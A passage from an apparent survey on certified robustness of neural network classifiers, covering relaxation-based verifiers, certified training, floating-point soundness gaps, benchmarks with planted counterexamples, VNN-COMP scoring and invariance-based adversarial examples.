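Each of the two older certificates, the linear relaxation and the gradient certificate, works on the network trained for it but fails almost completely on the other. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute this to the special conditions under which each certificate is tight. The linear relaxation is exact for a ReLU that stays on one side of its bend. On a typical image, only 20% of the hidden neurons switch sides in the network trained for the linear relaxation, but 75% do in the one trained for the gradient certificate. The gradient certificate bounds the gradient over the whole input space, so it is loose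 for a network whose gradient is small only near real images.

The semidefinite relaxation does well on all three networks, although none of them had trained against it. It starts from the fact that z = relu(v) is equivalent to three conditions:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ v,  z(z − v) = 0

It then treats each product of two neurons' values as a new variable, so the conditions become linear. The table of all these products must also be positive semidefinite, as any table of real products is, and this requirement links the neurons to one another. For example, let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and consider the largest value of

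relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂)

The true maximum is 2. IBP gives 4 because it lets both terms reach 2 at once. The linear relaxation gives 3, and the semidefinite one gives 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

The tighter relaxation took about 25 minutes per image, compared with 5 for the linear program. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) solved the same relaxation with far less memory, which let them verify larger networks. They also started from tighter ranges for the hidden neurons. Certified accuracy on the PGD-trained network in the table rose from 82% to 91.0%, although the network had not changed.

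Their main experiments used convolutional networks trained without regard to any verifier:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified, linear relaxation | Certified, semidefinite relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 99.1% | 95.2% | 0.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, smaller | 74.2% | 53.0% | 5.8% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, larger | 80.3% | 64.0% | 2.2% | 32.8% |

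The MNIST network is robust on at least 87.8% of the test images, although it appears to have no provable robustness when only the linear relaxation is used. Certified training was therefore not necessary to make this network robust, but the proofs would have taken much less computation with it. The semidefinite proofs took up to three hours per image on a graphics processor. The method also does not scale easily, as the last row shows. The larger CIFAR-10 network resists PGD better than the smaller one but has lower certified accuracy, and Dathathri and colleagues found that the gap between PGD accuracy and certified accuracy kept growing with network size.

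### Training for faster exact verification

Instead of choosing a relaxation, training can target whatever makes exact verification slow. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, call a ReLU stable if it stays active, or stays inactive, for every permitted change to the image. A complete verifier has to split cases only on the unstable ones. They added a penalty to adversarial training for each ReLU, using interval bounds l and u on its input:

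−tanh(1 + l · u)

If l and u have the same sign, their product is positive and the penalty is close to −1. If they have opposite signs, the ReLU may be unstable, and the penalty rises towards +1 as the product becomes more negative. Interval bounds sometimes make a stable ReLU look unstable, but never the reverse, so the penalty applies to every unstable ReLU.

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the verifier could prove robustness for only 19% of images on an adversarially trained network, even with an hour per image. Before adding the stability penalty, Xiao and colleagues encouraged small weights during training and set the smallest to zero, which raised the figure to 89.1% with two minutes per image. Adding the penalty made verification a further 4 to 13 times faster on MNIST and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

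A stable ReLU should help any exact verifier that splits on ReLUs, so this kind of training is less tied to one program than training against a particular relaxation. (The experiments used a single verifier, based on mixed-integer programming.) But being easy to verify is still different from being robust, as the results with and without the penalty show:

| Setting | Stability penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
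|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | no | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% |
| | yes | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | no | 50.69% | 31.28% | 7.09% |
| | yes | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% |

On MNIST, the penalty let the verifier prove more images robust with almost no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy nearly tripled, but clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD both fell. The network trained with the penalty is probably less robust than the one trained without it, despite its much higher certified accuracy. This is uncertain because the true robust accuracy of the network trained without the penalty could be anywhere between 7.09% and 31.28%. Most of the gain in certified accuracy came from the verifier finishing within its two-minute limit on more images.

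Accuracy falls because the network can only form the boundaries between classes with ReLUs that switch, and it is linear around any image where every ReLU is stable. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs than their penalty allows.

### Why tighter relaxations often train worse networks

If training adapts a network to its verifier, a tighter verifier should be a better one to train against, because it demands less adaptation. In practice the loosest relaxation usually wins. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They also scored how tight each relaxation was on an ordinary MNIST network, where a higher score means that it certified more images across a range of radii:

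| Relaxation | Tightness score | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP bound | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ (equivalent to Wong and Kolter's) | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

The CROWN-IBP row uses that bound throughout training. The full CROWN-IBP method, which gradually switches to IBP, often avoids the problem.

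The paradox must come from the training process. hBox keeps IBP's limits for unstable ReLUs but treats everything else exactly, so with the same weights it is strictly tighter than IBP and certifies every image that IBP does. hBox would therefore score at least as well as IBP on the best possible weights for IBP, but training fails to find weights that good.

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the bounds, the first of which is discontinuity. In the earlier example, relu(x + w) + 1, CROWN uses a flat lower line when w is negative and a sloping one when w is positive, so the bound drops suddenly from 1 to almost 0 as w rises past zero. Gradient descent follows the local slope, which doesn't reflect this drop. hBox has similar jumps where a ReLU becomes stable, while IBP and DeepZ have none.

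The other property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound becomes as the weights change. If the first layer's weights move in a straight line, IBP's bounds change along straight segments. With DeepZ or CROWN, the bounds are ratios of polynomials, because the slope of each ReLU's upper line is itself a ratio that depends on the weights. The degree can reach

2 · 3ᴮ · Mᴮ⁺¹

for layers of M neurons, where B is the number of hidden layers after the first. Two hidden layers of 100 neurons already allow a degree of 60,000. That is a worst case, but complicated curves of this kind can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

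Jovanović and colleagues also tested discontinuity on its own. They loosened IBP by widening every range by a fixed amount before each ReLU, which gave 80.0% certified accuracy on MNIST. In other versions, the widening jumped suddenly between zero and that amount, which made the bounds strictly tighter than in the fixed version. Certified accuracy was 81.8% with few jumps, but fell to 57.0% with a thousand times as many. So jumps can lower certified accuracy even when the bounds are tighter, though the experiment does not show how much they matter in CROWN or hBox.

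*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* proposes another explanation, that linear relaxations restrict the network too much when the perturbation radius ε is large. As ε rose, the weights in one layer stopped growing and then shrank under Wong and Kolter's method, but kept growing under CROWN-IBP. Both explanations could be true.

Researchers have mostly trained networks against the relaxation that requires them to adapt the most, which affects how the networks transfer to other verifiers. Jovanović and colleagues also found that certifying with the relaxation used in training usually gave the best result.

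### How tight IBP becomes after training

A natural measure of tightness is the width of the true output range divided by the width of the range that IBP computes. It equals 1 when IBP is exact. For two layers of weights with no ReLU between them, and inputs that vary by r, the half-widths of the two ranges are

true: |W₂W₁| r  IBP: |W₂| |W₁| r

Suppose an input reaches the output by two paths, one multiplying it by 3 and the other by −2. The true effect is a factor of 1, but IBP allows for 5, so the ratio of the true factor to IBP's is 0.2. IBP is exact only if all the paths from an input to an output have the same sign. Training against IBP therefore discourages paths that partly cancel.

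A network can adapt almost completely to the verifier used in its training. Slow methods based on linear and mixed-integer programming certified 27.1% accuracy at ε = 8/255 for Gowal's CIFAR-10 network trained without the added PGD loss. According to *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, IBP alone certified 26.5%, so the far more powerful methods added only 0.6 percentage points.

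### What provable networks can represent

The approximation theorem of Baader and colleagues implies that a network can be provable with IBP without losing accuracy. They conclude that if training fails to find such a network, either the network was too small or the optimiser did not succeed.

Size could be the obstacle. The construction cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from small bumps placed on a grid. Each slice's output stays between fixed limits, and only a few slices can be uncertain for any one box, so the total error remains small. But the grid covers the entire input space, so for images it would be far too large to build.

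The approximation also cannot always be made exact. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* shows that common linear relaxations can exactly bound networks for all convex functions of one variable, but IBP can do so only for some. For example, a network can compute |x| as relu(x) + relu(−x). For x between −1 and 1, IBP gives a range of 0 to 2, but the true range is 0 to 1. Even the best relaxation that treats ReLUs one at a time cannot be exact for the maximum of two numbers.

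These limits apply only to bounds that are exact on every box. Verifying a classifier only requires a lower bound on the margin that is above zero, so an approximate bound is enough wherever the true margin exceeds the approximation error.

Multi-neuron relaxations, which bound several ReLUs together, reduce the need to adapt the network to the verifier. For example, the maximum of x₁ and x₂ equals x₂ + relu(x₁ − x₂). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the best single-neuron relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that a relaxation which also relates the ReLU to x₂ gives the constraint relu(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. This lowers the bound to exactly 1 without changing the network.

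Mao, Zhang and Vechev also prove that no such relaxation is exact for every network. In their example, the first layers can produce only points in a triangle with two thin spikes, which run along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). A convex set that contains both tips must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), which the first layers cannot produce. The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which has a minimum of 1 over the points the first layers can produce but equals 0 at (1, 1). The relaxation therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0. Relaxations that span several layers fail on deeper versions of the same network. The researchers have checked their proofs in the proof language Lean.

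They also show that every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by some network that a multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly on a given region. They suggest that training with these relaxations might therefore work better. The theorem only weakly supports this, because the proof clips the output to its true range, which must be known in advance. Clipping also works for IBP on a single region. For the maximum function discussed above, clipping the output at 1 by computing 1 − relu(1 − f) makes IBP's range exactly 0 to 1.

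Multi-neuron relaxations also take a lot of computation. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes applying them only to a small set of neurons chosen by a heuristic. Verifiers that use these relaxations could certify more of the networks that were not trained to be verifiable, but training against such verifiers is a separate problem, which Mao, Zhang and Vechev leave to future work. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) report that IBP was still the most effective relaxation to train with.

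### Attacks and certificates on the same networks

*CTBENCH* also gives the best evidence of what certified networks give up. It trained seven-layer networks of one design with each method, then attacked them and verified them with MN-BaB, a complete verifier that uses multi-neuron relaxations. EDAC in the table is a stronger form of adversarial training. All figures are for CIFAR-10:

| Radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
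|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 2/255 | PGD | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| | EDAC | 89.2% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| | IBP | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| ε = 8/255 | PGD | 78.7% | 35.9% | about 0% |
| | EDAC | 79.0% | 42.5% | about 0% |
| | IBP | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |

A small gap between the last two columns means that the attack and the verifier have together determined whether the network is robust on almost every image. The network may still not be especially robust. At ε = 2/255, the gap is 0.1 points for IBP and 3.3 for MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP uses less IBP in training, which made the network somewhat harder to verify but at least eight points more robust.

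A large gap is harder to interpret, because the attack may have missed counterexamples or the verifier may have run out of time. As with the adversarially trained teachers, the zeros for PGD and EDAC come from only ten images each. The semidefinite results on MNIST show that a stronger verifier can close most of a gap like this, but nobody has done this for these larger CIFAR-10 networks.

As in the comparison of students with their teachers, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 suffers more at the larger radius. Under attack, however, the MTL-IBP network is about five points less accurate than the PGD-trained one at ε = 2/255 but level with it at ε = 8/255, where only EDAC is well ahead. Networks trained to be easy to verify lose much less accuracy on MNIST, which is a simpler task. At ε = 0.3, IBP training gives 94.3% accuracy under attack, slightly more than the 93.8% from PGD training, and clean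 accuracy is less than one point lower.

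## Can a verifier certify a network that is not robust?

By definition, a sound verifier never proves a false property. But researchers usually establish soundness for an algorithm that works with real numbers, while the verifier itself is a program that rounds its results and may contain mistakes. The network it analyses is also a mathematical function, which differs slightly from the program that eventually classifies images. A certificate can therefore be false because of rounding inside the verifier, because the deployed network computes something different from the network on paper, or because of an ordinary bug. (A true certificate can mislead too, if the specification leaves out something important.)

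Researchers have found all of these failures. Those caused by rounding have so far needed specially chosen inputs, tiny radii or deliberately altered weights. Bugs are the greater danger in practice, and one led a well-known verifier to report proofs for an entire competition benchmark.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits: 24 in single precision and 53 in double precision. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to a number it can store. Double precision has no room for the odd number 2⁵³ + 1, so adding 1 to 2⁵³ has no effect. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this to show that the order of addition can change the answer:

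(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0,  but  (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

A neuron in a large network may add up thousands of products. Graphics processors add parts of such a sum in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next. The resulting rounding errors are usually tiny. For n products in single precision, the error is at most about n · 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, or 0.006% of that sum for 1,000 products. The error matters when large products cancel and leave a small result, or when a proof depends on a margin very close to zero.

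### Rounding errors and a complete verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for such margins in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns each problem into a mixed-integer linear program and passes it to a commercial solver. Their networks were small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with PGD and the stability penalty of Xiao and colleagues. The weights came from this training alone, so only the inputs were unusual.

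They adjusted the brightness of test images until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness. Such borderline images exist for any continuous network that is robust somewhere and does not give every input the same label. The worst-case margin changes continuously between images. It is positive at the robust image and negative at an image with a different label, so it must take values just above zero in between. At those values, a rounding error can change the label.

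Jia and Rinard tested 32 images from each of two datasets with five ways of computing the network's convolutions, which gave 320 cases. In 82 of these, they found a counterexample within a region that MIPVerify had declared robust. CIFAR-10 accounted for 66 of the 82. They found counterexamples in 32 of the 64 cases that used the Winograd method, which computes convolutions faster but with larger rounding errors. Some of the other searches failed because the verifier ran out of time, so more than 82 cases were probably vulnerable.

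This experiment does not separate the solver's rounding from the network's. According to Szász and colleagues, Zombori and others specifically exploited numerical errors in the mixed-integer solver in their 2021 work. Verifiers that only propagate bounds, and round them safely, do not have this weakness.

Incomplete verifiers have some accidental protection against false certificates because their bounds are loose. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the adjusted ones, where the true margin was too small for it to detect. Jia and Rinard could make CROWN issue a false certificate only by constructing a network for that purpose. They still warn against relying on loose bounds, or on verifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness at 0.09999, because neither approach comes with a proof that the gap is larger than the rounding error.

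### The network on paper and the network in use

Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not solve the whole problem, because the deployed network still rounds. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* calls this difference between exact and deployed arithmetic the implementation gap. Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the outputs that a particular computer can produce.

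The sum above shows how a verifier's proof can hold for real numbers but not for a computer's output. Suppose the specification requires the result to be greater than 0.5. A careful verifier rounds each lower limit down and each upper limit up (outward rounding). If it computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ first and then adds 1, it obtains the exact range from 1 to 1 and proves the property. The proof is correct for real numbers, but a computer that adds the numbers in the other order outputs 0, which violates the specification.

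If the verifier had followed the computer's order, it would have obtained a range from 0 to 2 and returned "unknown". Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the deployed result if the orders that give the smallest and largest values are known. In practice these orders are rarely known, and a long sum has far too many possible orders to try. The researchers argue that this makes practical soundness much harder to compute.

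They also showed that someone could exploit this gap by building networks that behave normally in some computing environments but misclassify inputs in another. In their tests, these networks misled every verifier. The environment triggers the change regardless of the input, so even extensive testing in a different environment would not reveal it. This matters most to anyone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier.

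Randomised smoothing, which certifies a vote over noisy copies of an image, also has a gap between its proof and its implementation. The proof assumes noise that can take any real value. On a computer, both the noise and the noisy pixels come from a finite set of numbers, so the copies of two nearby images can differ in ways that the formula for the radius ignores. The usual 0.1% allowance for sampling error does not cover this error, because more samples would not remove it.

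### Lipschitz certificates

Lipschitz certificates are a good test of whether a loose bound absorbs rounding errors in practice. Like SortNet's proofs, they use a limit L on how much the margin m(x) can change per unit of change in the image x. If

m(x) > L · ε

then no perturbation of length ε can change the label. Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier that performs this check in exact fractions, with a formal proof that the program is correct. This leaves neither rounding inside the certifier nor, if the proof's assumptions hold, bugs in it. As they noted, the guarantee still assumes that the network runs in real arithmetic.

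Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates on all three networks that Tobler and colleagues had used, but at Euclidean radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter. When the same networks ran in half precision, which keeps only 11 significant bits, the radii rose as high as 0.009. That is about the distance an image moves when five of its pixels each change by one brightness level.

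Murray then looked for false certificates at the usual radii, using real test images and allowing only perturbations that an ordinary image file could store. The search found none for the original networks. Murray also altered the weights so that rounding errors grew by about six orders of magnitude, while the outputs in real arithmetic hardly changed. The altered networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but the certifier now issued false certificates for ordinary images:

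| Dataset | Radius (Euclidean) | False certificates found, original weights | False certificates found, altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 | 24 (0.25% of certified images) |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 0 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 (7.9%) |

The search used PGD, so the true numbers may be higher. The certifier could not distinguish the original networks from the altered ones because they are almost the same in real arithmetic. The original certificates held only because the rounding errors happened to be small, and the certifier did not check for this.

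### SoundnessBench and planted counterexamples

Rounding usually affects a proof only when a margin is nearly zero. A bug can make a bound wrong by any amount, but the bug is hard to notice on the problems verifiers are built for. If one verifier reports a proof and nobody can find a counterexample, the proof may be a real advance or the result of an error.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) contains problems with deliberately planted counterexamples, so the correct answer is known. It has 26 networks with nine designs, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks and small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Each input is a set of only 10, 25 or 75 random numbers rather than a real image. The input values lie between −1 and 1, and the perturbation radius is 0.2 or 0.5.

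For each network, Zhou and colleagues chose 10 inputs and, near each one, a point that the network would be trained to misclassify. They also chose 10 inputs without these planted counterexamples, so that a verifier's developers could not assume that every "proved" answer was wrong. They then trained the network with two losses. One made it misclassify the planted points, and the other, an adversarial training loss, removed counterexamples that an attack could find easily.

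These aims conflict because adversarial training also tends to correct the planted errors. Zhou and colleagues made the errors easier to hide by requiring the wrong class to score only 0.01 higher than the right one. They also trained on perturbations from the last 300 passes through the data, because training only on the latest ones kept undoing earlier progress.

They then attacked each network using PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, followed by AutoAttack. Of the 260 planted points, 206 remained hidden. On two of the networks, they measured the distance from the hidden points to the nearest correctly classified input, which averaged 0.00026 and 0.00073 in the L-infinity norm. An attack would have to land almost exactly on such a point to find it.

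Any "proved" answer for one of the 206 problems must be false. The table shows how many false proofs each verifier gave within the limit of 100 seconds. Three of the verifiers also competed in later competitions, but these are versions from 2023 and 2024:

| Verifier | Average-pooling networks (20 problems) | Tanh networks (18) | Vision transformers (20) | All other networks (148) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
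| α,β-CROWN, splitting on activations | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on activations | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou 2023 | 0 | 10 | 19 | 0 |
| Marabou 2024 | 0 | 0 | not supported | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | not supported | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues traced the false proofs on average-pooling networks to a single mistake in auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use. An average-pooling layer slides a window across its input and outputs the average at each position. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width, so when a network used a different step, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. Its developers have since fixed the mistake.

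Because the two verifiers shared the library, both could have returned the same false answer, so their agreement was not independent evidence. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is still unknown, though its developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi, an external solver.

A verifier can also avoid false proofs by proving very little. On one group of convolutional networks, PyRAT proved 25% of the problems without planted counterexamples, compared with 45% for α,β-CROWN. PyRAT's lack of false proofs is still good evidence that it is sound, but it had fewer chances to produce one. Because the networks in SoundnessBench are small and artificial, a verifier that passes may still have bugs in layers or situations that the benchmark does not include.

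### Judging verifiers without an answer key

The main public test of verifiers is VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool on the same problems. For most of these problems, nobody knows the correct answer beforehand. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for an incorrect one, and gets nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time.

If one tool answers "proved" and another answers "violated", the second must supply a counterexample. The organisers run the network on it, and if it violates the specification, the "proved" answer is wrong. If no tool supplies a valid counterexample, "proved" counts as correct. This rule catches a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample that the verifier missed.

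With these scores, a tool can gain points on average by guessing "proved". If p is the chance that another tool refutes the answer, the expected score for guessing is 10(1 − p) − 150p, which is positive when p is below 1/16. On benchmarks whose designers have removed problems with easily found counterexamples, p may be much lower than that.

This weakness showed up in 2023 in one such benchmark, which consisted of vision-transformer problems. Marabou reported proofs for all of them, and no tool could refute the proofs. The organisers later found that they were unsound because of the way Marabou used an external solver. The networks had ordinary robust training and no planted counterexamples. But the benchmark's designers had removed images for which a strong PGD attack found a counterexample, so many of the properties may have been true even though Marabou had not proved them.

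Rounding also makes the scoring harder. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same counterexample could violate a specification on one computer but not on another. The organisers therefore published two sets of results. One accepted only counterexamples that violated the specification on their own computer with no tolerance, and the other also accepted those that fell short by up to one millionth.

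*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* explains that the organisers then changed the rule because a tolerance can turn a true property into a false one, so that a correct proof and a "valid" counterexample contradict each other. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to lie exactly within the specified region. If its output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the organisers could not use that counterexample to penalise another tool's proof.

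These are the incorrect results in the regular track, where a dash means that the tool did not take part:

| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
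| Agate | – | – | 955 |

These counts include claims of a violation without a valid counterexample, so not all of them are false proofs. Agate, an early prototype, had a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples it submitted, which explains at least part of its total. The leading tools made very few detectable errors. Of 3,373 problems in the 2026 regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 with one incorrect result. Vibecheck solved 3,108 with none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

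SobolBox's results depended heavily on the scoring rule. It samples inputs and searches outwards from the most promising ones, and its developer describes its "proved" answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Under the exact rule in 2025, it received credit for 1,122 of these answers, more than PyRAT did. Allowing a tolerance of one millionth reduced that number by 382, to 740, and raised its incorrect results by the same amount.

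Problems with known answers avoid this dependence on other tools. One competition benchmark, SAT ReLU, encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks in much the same way as the proof that verification is NP-complete. Half of the puzzles have a solution. The 2026 competition also included 60 problems like those in SoundnessBench. Its organisers say they will explore using known answers to score such benchmarks.

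### How to prevent false certificates

Outward rounding protects a verifier from its own rounding errors. To protect against the deployed network's errors as well, the bounds have to cover every result its arithmetic could produce. Murray does this for Lipschitz certificates by adding two terms to the check:

computed margin at x − L · ε − (E_x + E_ball) > 0

E_x bounds the rounding error at the original image x, and E_ball bounds it at every other image in the region. Both are needed because the Lipschitz bound holds only in real arithmetic. E_x relates the computed margin at x to the real margin there, the Lipschitz bound relates that to the real margin at the perturbed image, and E_ball relates that to the computed margin at the perturbed image.

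The new check rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. It still took only milliseconds per image and reduced certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10. Most of the loss there disappeared when Murray measured the network's actual rounding errors against a more precise run. Outward rounding can eliminate many more certificates in other verifiers. On most of the networks Murray tested, GPUPoly, an existing verifier that accounts for rounding, lost most of its single-precision certificates because of its own rounding-error limits.

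Murray's error limits hold for any order of addition, which answers part of the objection from Szász and colleagues. But the limits do not cover every shortcut that deployed software takes. Jia and Rinard point out that Winograd convolutions or lower-precision hardware could invalidate a guarantee derived for ordinary sums. They recommend specifying which implementations each verifier's results apply to.

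Another option is to change the network's arithmetic so that rounding errors cannot accumulate. If every correct result is a multiple of 0.01 and the computed result is never wrong by more than 0.004, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the correct value. Networks that restrict weights and activations to a few values can work this way, and a verifier can then analyse exactly what the computer will do. Jia and Rinard note that researchers know less about training and verifying such networks robustly.

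Bugs need a different remedy. A verifier can output a proof along with its answer, and a smaller, separate program can check the proof. For the toy network f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x) + 0.1, the proof could list the two halves of the region and the calculation that gives 0.1 on each. The checker would confirm that the halves cover the whole region and that the calculations are right, without repeating the search that found the halves. It would also have caught the pooling error if it handled the pooling layer correctly.

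Such proofs can be very long. Verifying the drone controller trained with CT-BaB took about 20 million boxes, and a proof would need an entry for each. Zhou and colleagues add that existing proof-producing verifiers each depend on a particular base verifier, so they can't check the answers of most other tools. The VNN-COMP organisers describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

Another approach is to prove that the certifier's own code is correct, as Tobler and colleagues did. This is practical for a Lipschitz check because the program is short, whereas a verifier with branch and bound, external solvers and GPU code is much larger. Their certifier avoids bugs and rounding in its own calculations, but not the implementation gap. Murray's method closes that gap for fully connected networks, and the proof assistant Rocq has checked its theory, but the program that issues the certificates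 is unverified Python.

### Does ordinary training lead to false certificates?

The false certificates from Szász and colleagues, and those from Murray at the usual radii, required deliberately constructed or altered networks. So did the confirmed false proofs in SoundnessBench, though the pooling bug was already in the library and could have affected other networks. The main exception is Jia and Rinard's work on complete verifiers, which used ordinarily trained networks but adjusted the images to lie at the edge of what the verifier could prove.

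Ordinary networks also have some protection because verifiers such as α,β-CROWN start with an attack. A false certificate then requires both an error in the proof and a counterexample that PGD misses. Uesato and colleagues found such counterexamples to be rare on a PGD-trained network. A faulty verifier will therefore often give the right answer by luck on such networks, which may also be why bugs can go unnoticed for so long.

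Training against a verifier could change these odds. A loss like the one Li and colleagues describe does not reward a higher bound once the verifier has a proof, so training may leave many certificates that barely hold. Adding a margin to the loss should be an easy way to prevent this. The largest margin that Jia and Rinard overcame was 0.00032, well below the 0.01 that Abate and colleagues built into their loss, although the two are not directly comparable because they depend on the scale of each network's outputs.

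IBP training probably also reduces rounding errors, because it discourages weights that cancel, and cancellation makes these errors large compared with the result. Murray did the reverse, producing dangerous errors with large values that cancelled in real arithmetic but not on the computer.

Bugs are more worrying, because they can make a bound wrong by a large amount. If training had used the faulty pooling bounds, the supposed upper limit on the worst-case loss might have been below the true value for some weights. Minimising it could then have moved the network towards those weights, as happens in adversarial training with a weak attack. How often this happens is unknown. A direct test would be to introduce a bug into a verifier, train networks against it, and count the false certificates with a corrected verifier, but none of these studies did this.

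## Can a correct certificate still fail to protect?

A correct certificate proves that the network gives the same label to every input in a region. It doesn't prove that this label is right throughout the region, or that an attacker will stay inside it. Most attacks that researchers have described as breaking certified defences exploit one of these gaps. They show that the specification is wrong, but the proof remains valid.

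### Changing the digit but not the label

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied invariance-based adversarial examples, in which a change to an image alters its meaning but not the label the network gives it. Ordinary adversarial examples do the reverse. If an invariance-based example lies inside a certified region, the network is certain to get it wrong, because the proof rules out any label but the old one.

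Their main target was an MNIST network trained with CROWN-IBP, which had a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. This radius is large for handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly close to 0 (black) or 1 (white). An attacker can add a stroke by raising the black background to 0.4, or fade one by lowering white ink to 0.6. At ε = 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square, so no classifier could be robust.

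For each of 100 random test digits, a program looked for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations. It then altered the original to look more like that image, within the limit of ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The judges were reliable, since they agreed unanimously on 98 of 100 unaltered digits. These are the results at ε = 0.4:

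| | Automated changes | Handmade changes |
|---|---|---|
| People agreed on a new label | 37% | 88% |
| Network gave the original label | 96% | not reported |
| Network agreed with people | 63% | 12% |

The paper's introduction gives 60% instead of 63%, without explaining the difference. In both columns, the first and last figures add up to 100%, so the network probably agreed with people on very few of the new labels. It kept giving the original label, as its certificates required, so it was not guessing, although Tramèr and colleagues describe 12% as no better than chance.

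If the 50 handmade digits are typical, the 87% of test digits with certificates and the 88% that a person could change overlap by at least 75%. Each digit in the overlap would have a valid certificate and also an altered version, inside the certified region, that people read as a different digit. The problem depends heavily on the radius. At ε = 0.3, people changed their label for only 21% of the automated images and 26% of the handmade ones.

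### The trade-off between two kinds of error

A smaller radius excludes these images, but it also excludes harmless changes that a classifier should ignore. Tramèr and colleagues generalize this argument. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives image x a different true label, and suppose that some larger change does not change that label. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel might be one, since it can turn pixels along the edges from black to white.

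If the training radius is at most ε*(x), the harmless change lies outside the region and the network may mislabel it. If the radius is larger than ε*(x), the region contains an image whose correct label differs from that of x, and a network robust on the whole region must mislabel that image.

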